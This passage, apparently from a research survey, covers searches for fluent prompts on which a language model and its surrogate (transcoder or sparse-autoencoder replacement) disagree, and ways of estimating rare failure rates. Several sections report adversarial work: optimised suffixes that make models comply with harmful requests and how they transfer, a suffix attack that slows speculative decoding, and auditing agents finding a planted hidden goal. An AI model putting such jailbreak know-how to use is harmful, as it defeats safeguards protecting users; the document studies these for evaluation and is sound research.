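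In the last row of the table, the constraint ensured that each model assigned the synthetic sentence at least as high a probability as the original, but people usually preferred the original. When GPT-2 was the accepting model and the 2-gram table the rejecting one, people chose the synthetic sentence in 22 of 100 cases. One such edit turned "I always cover for him and make excuses" into "We either wish for it or ourselves do" and raised GPT-2's log-probability slightly, from −36.46 to −36.15.

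That is an average surprise of 4.5 per word, well below the cross-entropy limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used. The search also produced "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope", which GPT-2 scores at 5.1, also well below the limit. A sentence can thus meet a fluency limit scored by M and still be incoherent. The search looks for sentences that M accepts and S does not, including those that M overrates.

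The rejecting models matched human judgments much better. When the search had lowered a sentence's probability under a model, people usually agreed that the sentence had become less likely. In a disagreement search, M may therefore accept a broken sentence that S rejects, so that S differs from M only because it scores the sentence more sensibly. This is a failure of imitation, but not one on natural text. Scoring fluency with a third model would remove the cases that only M overrates.

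Human preference is also a stricter test than grammar. The search changed "This is why I will never understand boys" to "This is why I will never kiss boys". All ten people found the original more likely, but the new sentence is still normal English. The figures therefore overstate how much of the synthetic text was unnatural.

Golan and colleagues also noticed that starting from natural sentences with below-average probability typically led to more controversial results. A less probable starting sentence sets a looser limit, which gives the search more words to choose from. This fits a trade-off between fluency and search power, but they do not report the size of the effect.

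A controversial sentence is not quite the same thing as a prompt with a high D(x). For two models that read from left to right,

$$\ln\frac{P_M(s)}{P_S(s)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{P_M(s_t\mid s_{<t})}{P_S(s_t\mid s_{<t})}$$

Many small disagreements can make the left side large. Suppose that at every position M gives the actual next word a probability of 0.05 and S gives it 0.0075, and that both divide the remaining probability in the same proportions. Each position then adds 1.9 to the sum, which reaches 15 over eight words, although the divergence D is only about 0.05 at every position. An experimenter who finds a controversial sentence should therefore compute D after each of its words before calling any part of it a high-divergence prompt.

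The nine models differ in design and training data, and none was built to imitate another, so large disagreements between them are unsurprising. A follow-up experiment used more closely related pairs, each made up of two ways of computing a sentence's probability from the same network. One method sums each word's log-probability given all the other words. The other fills in the sentence in 100 random orders and averages the results. On random natural sentences, the first method predicted human choices at least as well as the second.

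The search then found "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub". With RoBERTa, this string has a log-probability of −21.9 by the first method and −164.7 by the second. The first method also gave it a higher score than a clumsy but recognisable sentence, whereas all 30 participants preferred the sentence. Two scores that had looked interchangeable on ordinary text therefore differed greatly on this string, although no reasonable fluency check would accept it.

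### DriftScope

A search can guarantee a grammatical prompt by fixing the sentence and choosing only a single word. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate images from text. These are not language models, and it compares how they process a prompt rather than which word they predict next. But the two models in each comparison are closely related, since one is an adapted version of the other, retrained either to draw a particular object or to stop drawing something, such as nudity.

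Researchers search for disagreements because averages can hide them. SPM, one of the adaptations to remove nudity, barely changed the model's usual summary scores. But when Laria and colleagues used the adapted model's images to classify photographs, accuracy on the worst-affected category fell by 18.9 percentage points.

An image model of this kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Along the way, cross-attention maps record how strongly each region of the image draws on each word of the prompt. For a prompt p and K fixed noise patterns z_k, DriftScope measures the divergence between the base model b and the adapted model m as

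$$D(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert A_b^{(\ell)}(p,z_k)-A_m^{(\ell)}(p,z_k)\bigr\rVert_1$$

where A^(ℓ) is the attention map at layer ℓ and the norm adds up absolute differences.

The prompt is a template such as "A photo of a dirty ___". A masked language model fills the gap, and the search changes its prediction by adjusting a few trainable vectors in front of the sentence. The Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which MATE-KD also uses, lets gradients pass through the choice of word. A fixed table maps the chosen word to the image model's vocabulary. Gradients flow back through both image models, whose parameters stay frozen.

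Laria and colleagues ran the search 100 times on each of five templates and kept the five high-drift words that came up most often. They generated 100 images per word from each model and compared the images. For reference, they reversed the objective to find low-drift words. In the table, more similar images have a higher similarity score and a lower perceptual distance.

| Adaptation | Similarity, high-drift words | Similarity, low-drift words | Distance, high-drift words | Distance, low-drift words |
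|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM (removal) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ESD (removal) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Scissorhands (removal) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Only SPM shows a clear separation between high-drift and low-drift words. Using it to remove nudity affected images of "body", "woman" and "goddess", which is plausible. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, there is practically no difference between the two groups. When Laria and colleagues adapted that model to draw a particular car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" appeared among both the five high-drift and the five low-drift words. Perhaps the masked model tends to produce these words after "A photo of a" whatever the objective, in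 which case ranking words by frequency would make the problem worse.

The experiment doesn't compare its search with random words or another search method, so it can't show how much the optimisation contributes. With language models, a search over a single gap in a template wouldn't need optimisation. Testing each of 30,000 words in the gap takes 60,000 forward passes through M and S together, fewer than the 153,600 that one EPO run would need. This would find the exact maximum for the template, but it would miss every disagreement that depends on two words or on a different sentence.

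### Draft models

Some language models already run alongside an imitation of themselves. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up text generation, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Under the standard rule, the probability that the large model accepts a drafted token is

$$\sum_v\min\bigl(P_M(v),\,P_S(v)\bigr)$$

where S is the draft model. The sum is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls as they move apart, so an attack that causes rejections is a disagreement search on a fixed pair of language models.

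*Speedbumps* (2026) optimises suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt, to reduce the number of drafted tokens that the large model accepts. The method uses the large model's internals and either the draft model's full distribution or only the tokens it proposes. The study also tests suffixes on other draft and large models, and concludes that a suffix that changes one large model's output does not reliably change another's, even in the same family. Each pair of models will therefore probably need its own search. A suffix doesn't have to be natural text to slow a system down, so success at slowing it would not imply that fluent prompts can make the models disagree as much.

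### Small edits that change an interpretable description

The closest evidence on interpretable components is about sparse autoencoders. Their features are like a transcoder's, but they use them to reconstruct the model's internal state instead of an MLP's output.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much replacing or appending one token in a short text can change the active features. They adapted GCG to search for the token, using autoencoders on two Gemma models and one Llama model, and measured the overlap between the most active features before and after the edit. They limited the edit to one token but did not use a fluency penalty.

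A single token reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%. Other attacks, which tried to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text, nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. Attacks meant to switch off one chosen feature succeeded about 90% of the time.

To find out whether the underlying model had changed too, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the model's internal state. Each concept was a broad property of the texts, such as whether a news headline was about business. After the attacks, the share of texts on which the probes missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than 2 for most combinations of model and dataset.

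They take this as a sign that the model's internal representations stayed largely intact. But an autoencoder is a fixed function of the internal state, so its features can't change unless that state changes. The probes show only that one broad concept survived. A new word in a ten-word sentence may also introduce a new topic, which the features ought to reflect.

In the more telling test, Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym suggested by GPT-4.1-mini. The meaning stayed about the same, but only 66% to 73% of the top features remained. None of the individual features they had chosen to track switched on or off. The edit was fluent and nobody had optimised it, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the synonym changes the model's own state.

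A replacement model's features can be unstable without the divergence being high, because the model's output depends on the vector that its transcoders produce, and different sets of features can add up to nearly the same vector. The divergence could also grow while the features stay the same, if M's MLP output changes. Li and colleagues suspect that transcoders have the same weakness as autoencoders, but they did not test any transcoders.

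### A model with a sparse autoencoder inserted

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared whole models. They replaced the internal state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model from there. The result resembles a replacement model without error terms, except that they replaced the whole residual stream instead of an MLP's output, and did so at only one layer.

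They optimised suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests, using either the original model or the modified one, and then tried each set on both. They measured how often the attacks succeeded, not how much the outputs diverged. On Gemma-2 9B, suffixes optimised on the original model succeeded on that model in 77% of cases. The same suffixes succeeded in about 1% of cases on the version with the sparsest autoencoder, and in about 21% on the version with the least sparse one. When the autoencoder was near the end of the network, they succeeded in about half. Suffixes optimised on the modified model transferred to the original more often than the reverse.

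These results give a lower bound on disagreement. If suffixes succeed in 77% of cases on one model and 1% on the other, the two must behave differently on at least 76% of these prompts. Attacking one model produced inputs on which the pair disagreed, which almost never happened with the compressed image classifiers, probably because a very sparse reconstruction changes the model much more than compression does. The attacks also aim for a specific kind of response, and a small change in the model might make a finely tuned suffix fail.

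The modified models also behaved differently without any optimisation. Inserting the autoencoder at some layers made the model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. The Llama model with an autoencoder at layer 27 complied with 24% of them.

The search was harder with the autoencoder in place. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the final loss was 31% higher, and successive gradients pointed in much more similar directions. But when Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of steps in a test with 50 requests, the share of suffixes found on the modified Llama model that also worked on the original rose from 24% to 64%. A gradient search against a replacement model may likewise need more computation than one against M alone, since its gradients have to pass through sparse features at every layer.

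### The missing test on replacement models

Literature searches up to October 2026 found no study that runs a fluent disagreement search against a replacement model built from transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, though one may exist under a different name. Recent work still reports averages. For example, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds transcoders to a base model to imitate a version of it trained for reasoning. On 5 million tokens sampled from the reasoning model, the adapted model's top token differed from the reasoning model's 9.2% of the time, or 13.6% with the sparsest transcoders. Without transcoders, the base model's top token differed 39.2% of the time.

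Barez and colleagues also put the top-1 agreement of cross-layer transcoders at about 50%, so disagreements can be found without an optimiser. A search would have to show how large the divergence can get on natural text and what kind of text causes it. The existence of fluent disagreements would be in doubt only for a much more faithful surrogate.

The argument for scoring both models also applies to replacement models, since it depends only on how closely S follows M. The more faithful the transcoders are, the less an attack on M alone will reveal. The warning about using M to score fluency applies too, because GPT-2 itself gave broken sentences high enough probabilities to pass as fluent, whatever surrogate it was compared with. Newer models probably overrate fewer such sentences, so the 22-in-100 figure may not hold for them.

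The sizes of the disagreements in these studies do not carry over to M and its replacement model. Golan and colleagues compared models with different training histories, whereas a replacement model keeps M's attention weights and embeddings, which should make it more like M. But the replacement model's errors can compound from layer to layer, which a test with an autoencoder at one layer cannot show. We can't tell from these studies which effect is stronger.

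An experimenter who runs the search could also use a diagnostic from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, which replaces the first k layers, the last k layers or a single layer and measures the divergence each time. Running this diagnostic on one prompt found by the search would show whether a single bad transcoder causes the failure or small errors add up over many layers.

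## How common the disagreements are, and what a failed search shows

A fluent prompt with a high divergence proves that M and S can disagree on natural text, but it doesn't show how often they do. That frequency depends on the total probability of all the prompts on which they disagree. The prompt may never occur again, and one example is little evidence of how many others there are. The share of disagreements in a search's output doesn't measure this frequency either, because the search selected for disagreements. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) points out that methods that shift their prompts towards failures find where and how a model fails but don't preserve the probability of failure.

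If disagreements are common, counting them on random prompts is enough to estimate their rate. For a replacement model with 50% top-1 agreement, 10,000 prompts would give the disagreement rate to within about one percentage point. Rare or severe disagreements are harder to measure. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

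### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws prompts from a distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference between q and natural text p. Let E be the set of prompts on which the models disagree. Then

$$P_{x\sim p}(x\in E)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\in E]\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Each hit counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it is under natural text than under q.

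Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary prompts is about road closures, and the surrogate fails on a fifth of those and on nothing else. Its true failure rate is 0.002%. An experimenter draws 1,000 prompts, half about road closures and half from ordinary text.

| Kind of prompt | Share under p | Share under q | Weight p/q | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road closures | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 100 |
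| Everything else | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 0.002%, which matches the true rate. Without the weights it would be 10%. A plain sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts would have a 98% chance of containing no failures.

However, the experimenter has learned much less about other prompts. A single failure among them would have a weight of 2 and add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all the road closures together. Finding none in 500 draws is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Importance sampling therefore estimates the failures that q favours precisely, but is no better than plain sampling for the rest. If q never produced ordinary prompts, the estimate would leave out their failures without warning. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues mix some of p into q. If p makes up a share α of the mixture, no weight can exceed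 1/α.

The best possible q is p restricted to the failures, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Every draw from this q would be a failure, but sampling from it requires already knowing the failures. Training a model to approximate it also requires examples of failures. If failures have probability μ, ordinary sampling yields only one example per 1/μ attempts on average, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

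A disagreement search can supply examples faster, but its output is not automatically a usable sample. The weights require q(x), the probability of producing each prompt x, which is hard to compute for EPO. A language model trained to write such prompts would provide this probability. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains models to imitate the distribution of prompts that lead to a chosen behaviour. If that behaviour were a disagreement, such a model could serve as q.

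### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the main test of these ideas on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a model rank a given token first. Their models had one, two and four layers, and the prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use roughly 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

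They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability of tokens whose gradients suggest that they favour the target. It treats every position separately.
- Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) edits whole prompts step by step, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the parts are independent.
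- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then reads off how often the gap should close.

The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all targets and represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
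| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. But even the best estimates were rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if it always overestimated by a factor of about 11 or always underestimated by a factor of about 4.

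The loss also makes the methods look better than they are. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. On the same benchmark, they show that ITGIS and MHIS often find no prompt that triggers a very rare token and therefore return zero.

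QLD and GLD don't need to find a trigger. To show why this could matter, Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. The probability of a failure can therefore be known even when no search could find an example.

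### Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling

Let s(x) be the score that the model gives the target token after prompt x. MHIS draws prompts from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$$

which has the same form as the distribution q* derived earlier, with the target's score in place of the divergence and the temperature T in place of λ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a starting prompt from p.
2. Choose a random position i and compute the gradient of s(x) with respect to the token there. This gives an estimated effect g_v for every possible replacement v.
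3. Draw a replacement with probability proportional to p_i(v)e^(g_v/T), where p_i is the token distribution for that position.
4. Accept or reject the new prompt with the Metropolis-Hastings rule described earlier.
5. Repeat this 1,024 times and discard the results, so that the starting prompt has little influence. Then record the prompt after each of the next 2,048 steps. Wu and Hilton ran 32 such chains, which gave 65,536 recorded prompts.
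6. Weight the recorded prompts and compute the share of hits.

The weight p(x)/q(x) is proportional to e^(−s(x)/T). The unknown normalising constant can be estimated from the same prompts, and the result simplifies to

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j\in E}e^{-s(x_j)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s(x_j)/T}}$$

For example, suppose half the recorded prompts are hits with s/T = 6 and half are misses with s/T = 2. Each hit has a weight of 0.0025 and each miss 0.135, so the estimated share of hits is 1.8%.

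MHIS has not worked well on a larger model so far. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues developed a variant that rejects poor edits before running the model on them. On the one-layer model, it reduced the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. But on GPT-2, both the variant and the original gave estimates far from the true probabilities. The researchers suspect that the chains rarely reached the prompts that trigger the target.

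### Estimating the rate of disagreement

No published study applies MHIS to a model and its surrogate, so what follows is inference. The event E becomes "M and S choose different tokens". The algorithm also needs a score that rises as a disagreement gets closer. Let a be M's top token and s_S(v) the score that S gives token v. A suitable choice is

$$s(x)=\max_{v\ne a}s_S(v)-s_S(a)$$

which is positive exactly when S prefers another token. Unlike the divergence, this score generally has a useful gradient even when the two models agree perfectly, since it still indicates which edits would make S less sure of M's answer. Its drawback, like that of top-1 agreement, is that it leads to many near-ties. An experimenter who cares only about serious failures could count prompts with D(x) above some threshold and use D(x) as the score, but the gradient then vanishes again wherever the models agree.

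The choice of p is a bigger problem. Wu and Hilton drew every token independently, so one of their English prompts contains "is invent School not found from cm". The disagreement rate on such text could be much higher or lower than the rate on sentences people write. Drawing tokens independently also makes MHIS simpler, because changing one token leaves the probabilities of all the others unchanged.

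If p is a language model instead, a single swap can make every later token less likely. Suppose a swap lowers the log-probability of the prompt by 15 and raises s/T by 3. These changes alone multiply the acceptance ratio by e⁻¹², or about six in a million, so the chain would almost never make that swap. The language-model proposals described earlier should do better than gradient swaps here. Wu and Hilton suggested using a generative model as the input distribution but did not test it.

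Templates avoid the problem differently. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems. The text stays readable, and its probability is easy to compute because each blank is filled independently. They started with a uniform distribution over the options for each blank. In each round, they sampled problems, kept those the model got wrong and raised the probability of the options that occurred in them. After several rounds, they used the resulting distribution as q.

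This works because failures concentrate on a few inputs. In one template, 82% of the errors of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In the method's best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model runs to reach the same precision. But the method learns nothing from a round without failures, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method would suit circuit tests like those of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, where it could learn to sample kisses and necklaces more often, though the resulting rate would apply only to the template.

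### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting methods estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. An experimenter could draw 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the highest divergence, and use Metropolis-Hastings edits to turn these into 1,000 new prompts, all with divergence at least as high as the lowest among those 100. Each repetition raises this threshold. If 25% of the prompts exceed the target divergence after four stages, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.25, or 0.0025%.

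Eshra and colleagues use splitting to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses, and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. To get an exact distribution over prompts, they map random points to nearby token embeddings of an auxiliary model. The resulting tokens need not form sentences. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are suitable for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

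Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's final internal state instead of its prompts. Their method was usually closer to the truth than QLD on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where QLD tends to overestimate. QLD did better when the loss penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, so an auditor who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a failure might prefer it. Both methods model the states of one network, so applying them to disagreements would require modelling the joint distribution of M's and S's states. Neither method returns a prompt that someone could read.

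*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might keep the text natural. It samples only from the original language model and regularly shifts computation towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. If a language model wrote the prompts this way, the search would resemble beam search, but with weights that preserve the probabilities. For example, if the search replaced one promising opening with four copies, each copy would carry a quarter of the original's weight.

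Other methods extrapolate, such as the one in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, which estimates how often a model complies with harmful requests. It blends the model's token scores with those of a less safe version, measures the compliance rate for blends that comply often, and extends the trend to the original model. The method matched plain sampling at identifying prompts with which the model sometimes complies, using up to 30 times fewer responses. An experimenter could similarly blend a surrogate with a deliberately worse one, but the trend might not continue to the original surrogate.

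*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the most extreme queries in a small evaluation to a much larger number of queries. A corpus scan would apply this method by using the largest divergences in 100,000 prompts to predict the largest in 10 million. The forecast would miss a failure that has no milder versions in the smaller sample.

### Why a search finds nothing

If a search returns only small divergences, the surrogate may be faithful on fluent text, but there are three other common explanations. The optimiser may be too weak to reach the failures. The fluency limit may exclude them or block every path to them. The gradients may also vanish, because M and S agree at the starting prompts or because the relevant transcoder features are switched off. A few additional experiments can help separate these explanations.

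The most informative test of the search is to plant a difference with a known trigger and see whether the search finds it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* uses the same principle to test AI agents that audit models. The agents investigated models with intentionally inserted problems and uncovered one model's hidden goal.

An experimenter can plant a difference in a replacement model by choosing a feature with a narrow meaning, such as the surname feature that Dunefsky and colleagues examined, and setting its decoder vector to zero. The altered surrogate behaves exactly as before whenever the feature is inactive. Other features may compensate for the change, so the experimenter should first check that fluent prompts with such surnames now have a high divergence. Zeroing the vector imitates a feature that the transcoder missed. To imitate one that it wrongly activates, the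 experimenter can add a feature that responds to a harmless phrase and pushes the surrogate towards a wrong token. This added feature should be harder for a gradient search to find, since an inactive feature passes no gradient.

Testing a search on one planted disagreement is not enough. ContextBench's searches never found a trigger longer than one word, so finding a one-word plant is weak evidence that a search can find failures that require a combination of words. The plants should also differ in how rare their triggers are and how large a divergence they cause. Even if a search finds all 20 similar plants, its true success rate on plants of that kind could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

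Repeating a search from different random seeds shows how much its result depends on luck. In the 60 EPO runs described earlier, luck mattered a great deal. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a failure, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. More seeds don't help if all the runs face the same obstacle, such as a vanishing gradient.

A corpus scan that uses the same amount of computation directly tests the optimiser. To match one EPO run, the scan should cover about 0.9 million tokens, in prompts that have the same length and meet the same fluency limit. If the scan finds a larger divergence than the search did, the search missed a prompt that met its constraints.

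An experimenter can test whether the search did more than make the text stranger by comparing its results with random prompts of the same perplexity. These can be made by replacing tokens in natural sentences at random until the cross-entropy matches that of the search's results. Because the search reports its best result out of thousands, a fair comparison uses the most divergent of an equal number of random prompts. If the two are about equally divergent, the optimiser did no better than random sampling.

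An experimenter can check a failed search by removing the fluency limit. If the search then finds a large divergence, the optimiser and its gradients can work, at least on unnatural text. Restoring the limit in steps shows where the divergence disappears. If the search finds nothing even without the limit, the experimenter can measure the divergence on random strings. If it is large there, the search probably has a programming error or useless gradients. Replacing the tokens shortlisted using gradients with random ones can help show which.

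The table shows the results that each explanation would predict. Real results will be less clear-cut, and several explanations can be true at once.

| Explanation | Planted difference | Scan at equal computation | Search without a fluency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful surrogate | Found by most runs | Only small divergences | Small, or large only on unnatural text |
| Weak optimiser | Missed, or found by few seeds | May find larger divergences | Little better than random prompts |
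| Limit too strict | Found only with a looser limit | Larger divergences just above the limit | Large, including on readable text |
| Vanishing gradients | Missed, but sometimes found by random swaps | May find larger divergences | Small from ordinary text, larger from random strings |

A large divergence on unnatural text fits both the first and third rows. Reading the prompts just above the limit helps to tell which row applies. If those prompts include normal sentences with unusual words, the limit was too strict. If they are all broken text, the surrogate may be faithful on fluent prompts, or the search may be unable to move between fluent prompts without passing through broken ones. A search that rewrites several words per proposal can test the second possibility.

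Passing all of these tests still doesn't give a failure rate. For that, the experimenter needs a random sample, and a clean one supports only modest predictions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of failure on one task from the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after N independent prompts without a failure, the probability that the next n are also free of failures is

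$$\frac{N+1}{N+n+1}$$

After 100,000 clean prompts, there is a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will all be clean and only a 9% chance that the next million will be. A failed search could justify more optimism if the same method reliably found planted differences. How much more depends on how closely the planted differences resemble the surrogate's real errors, and the experimenter doesn't know how close the resemblance is.
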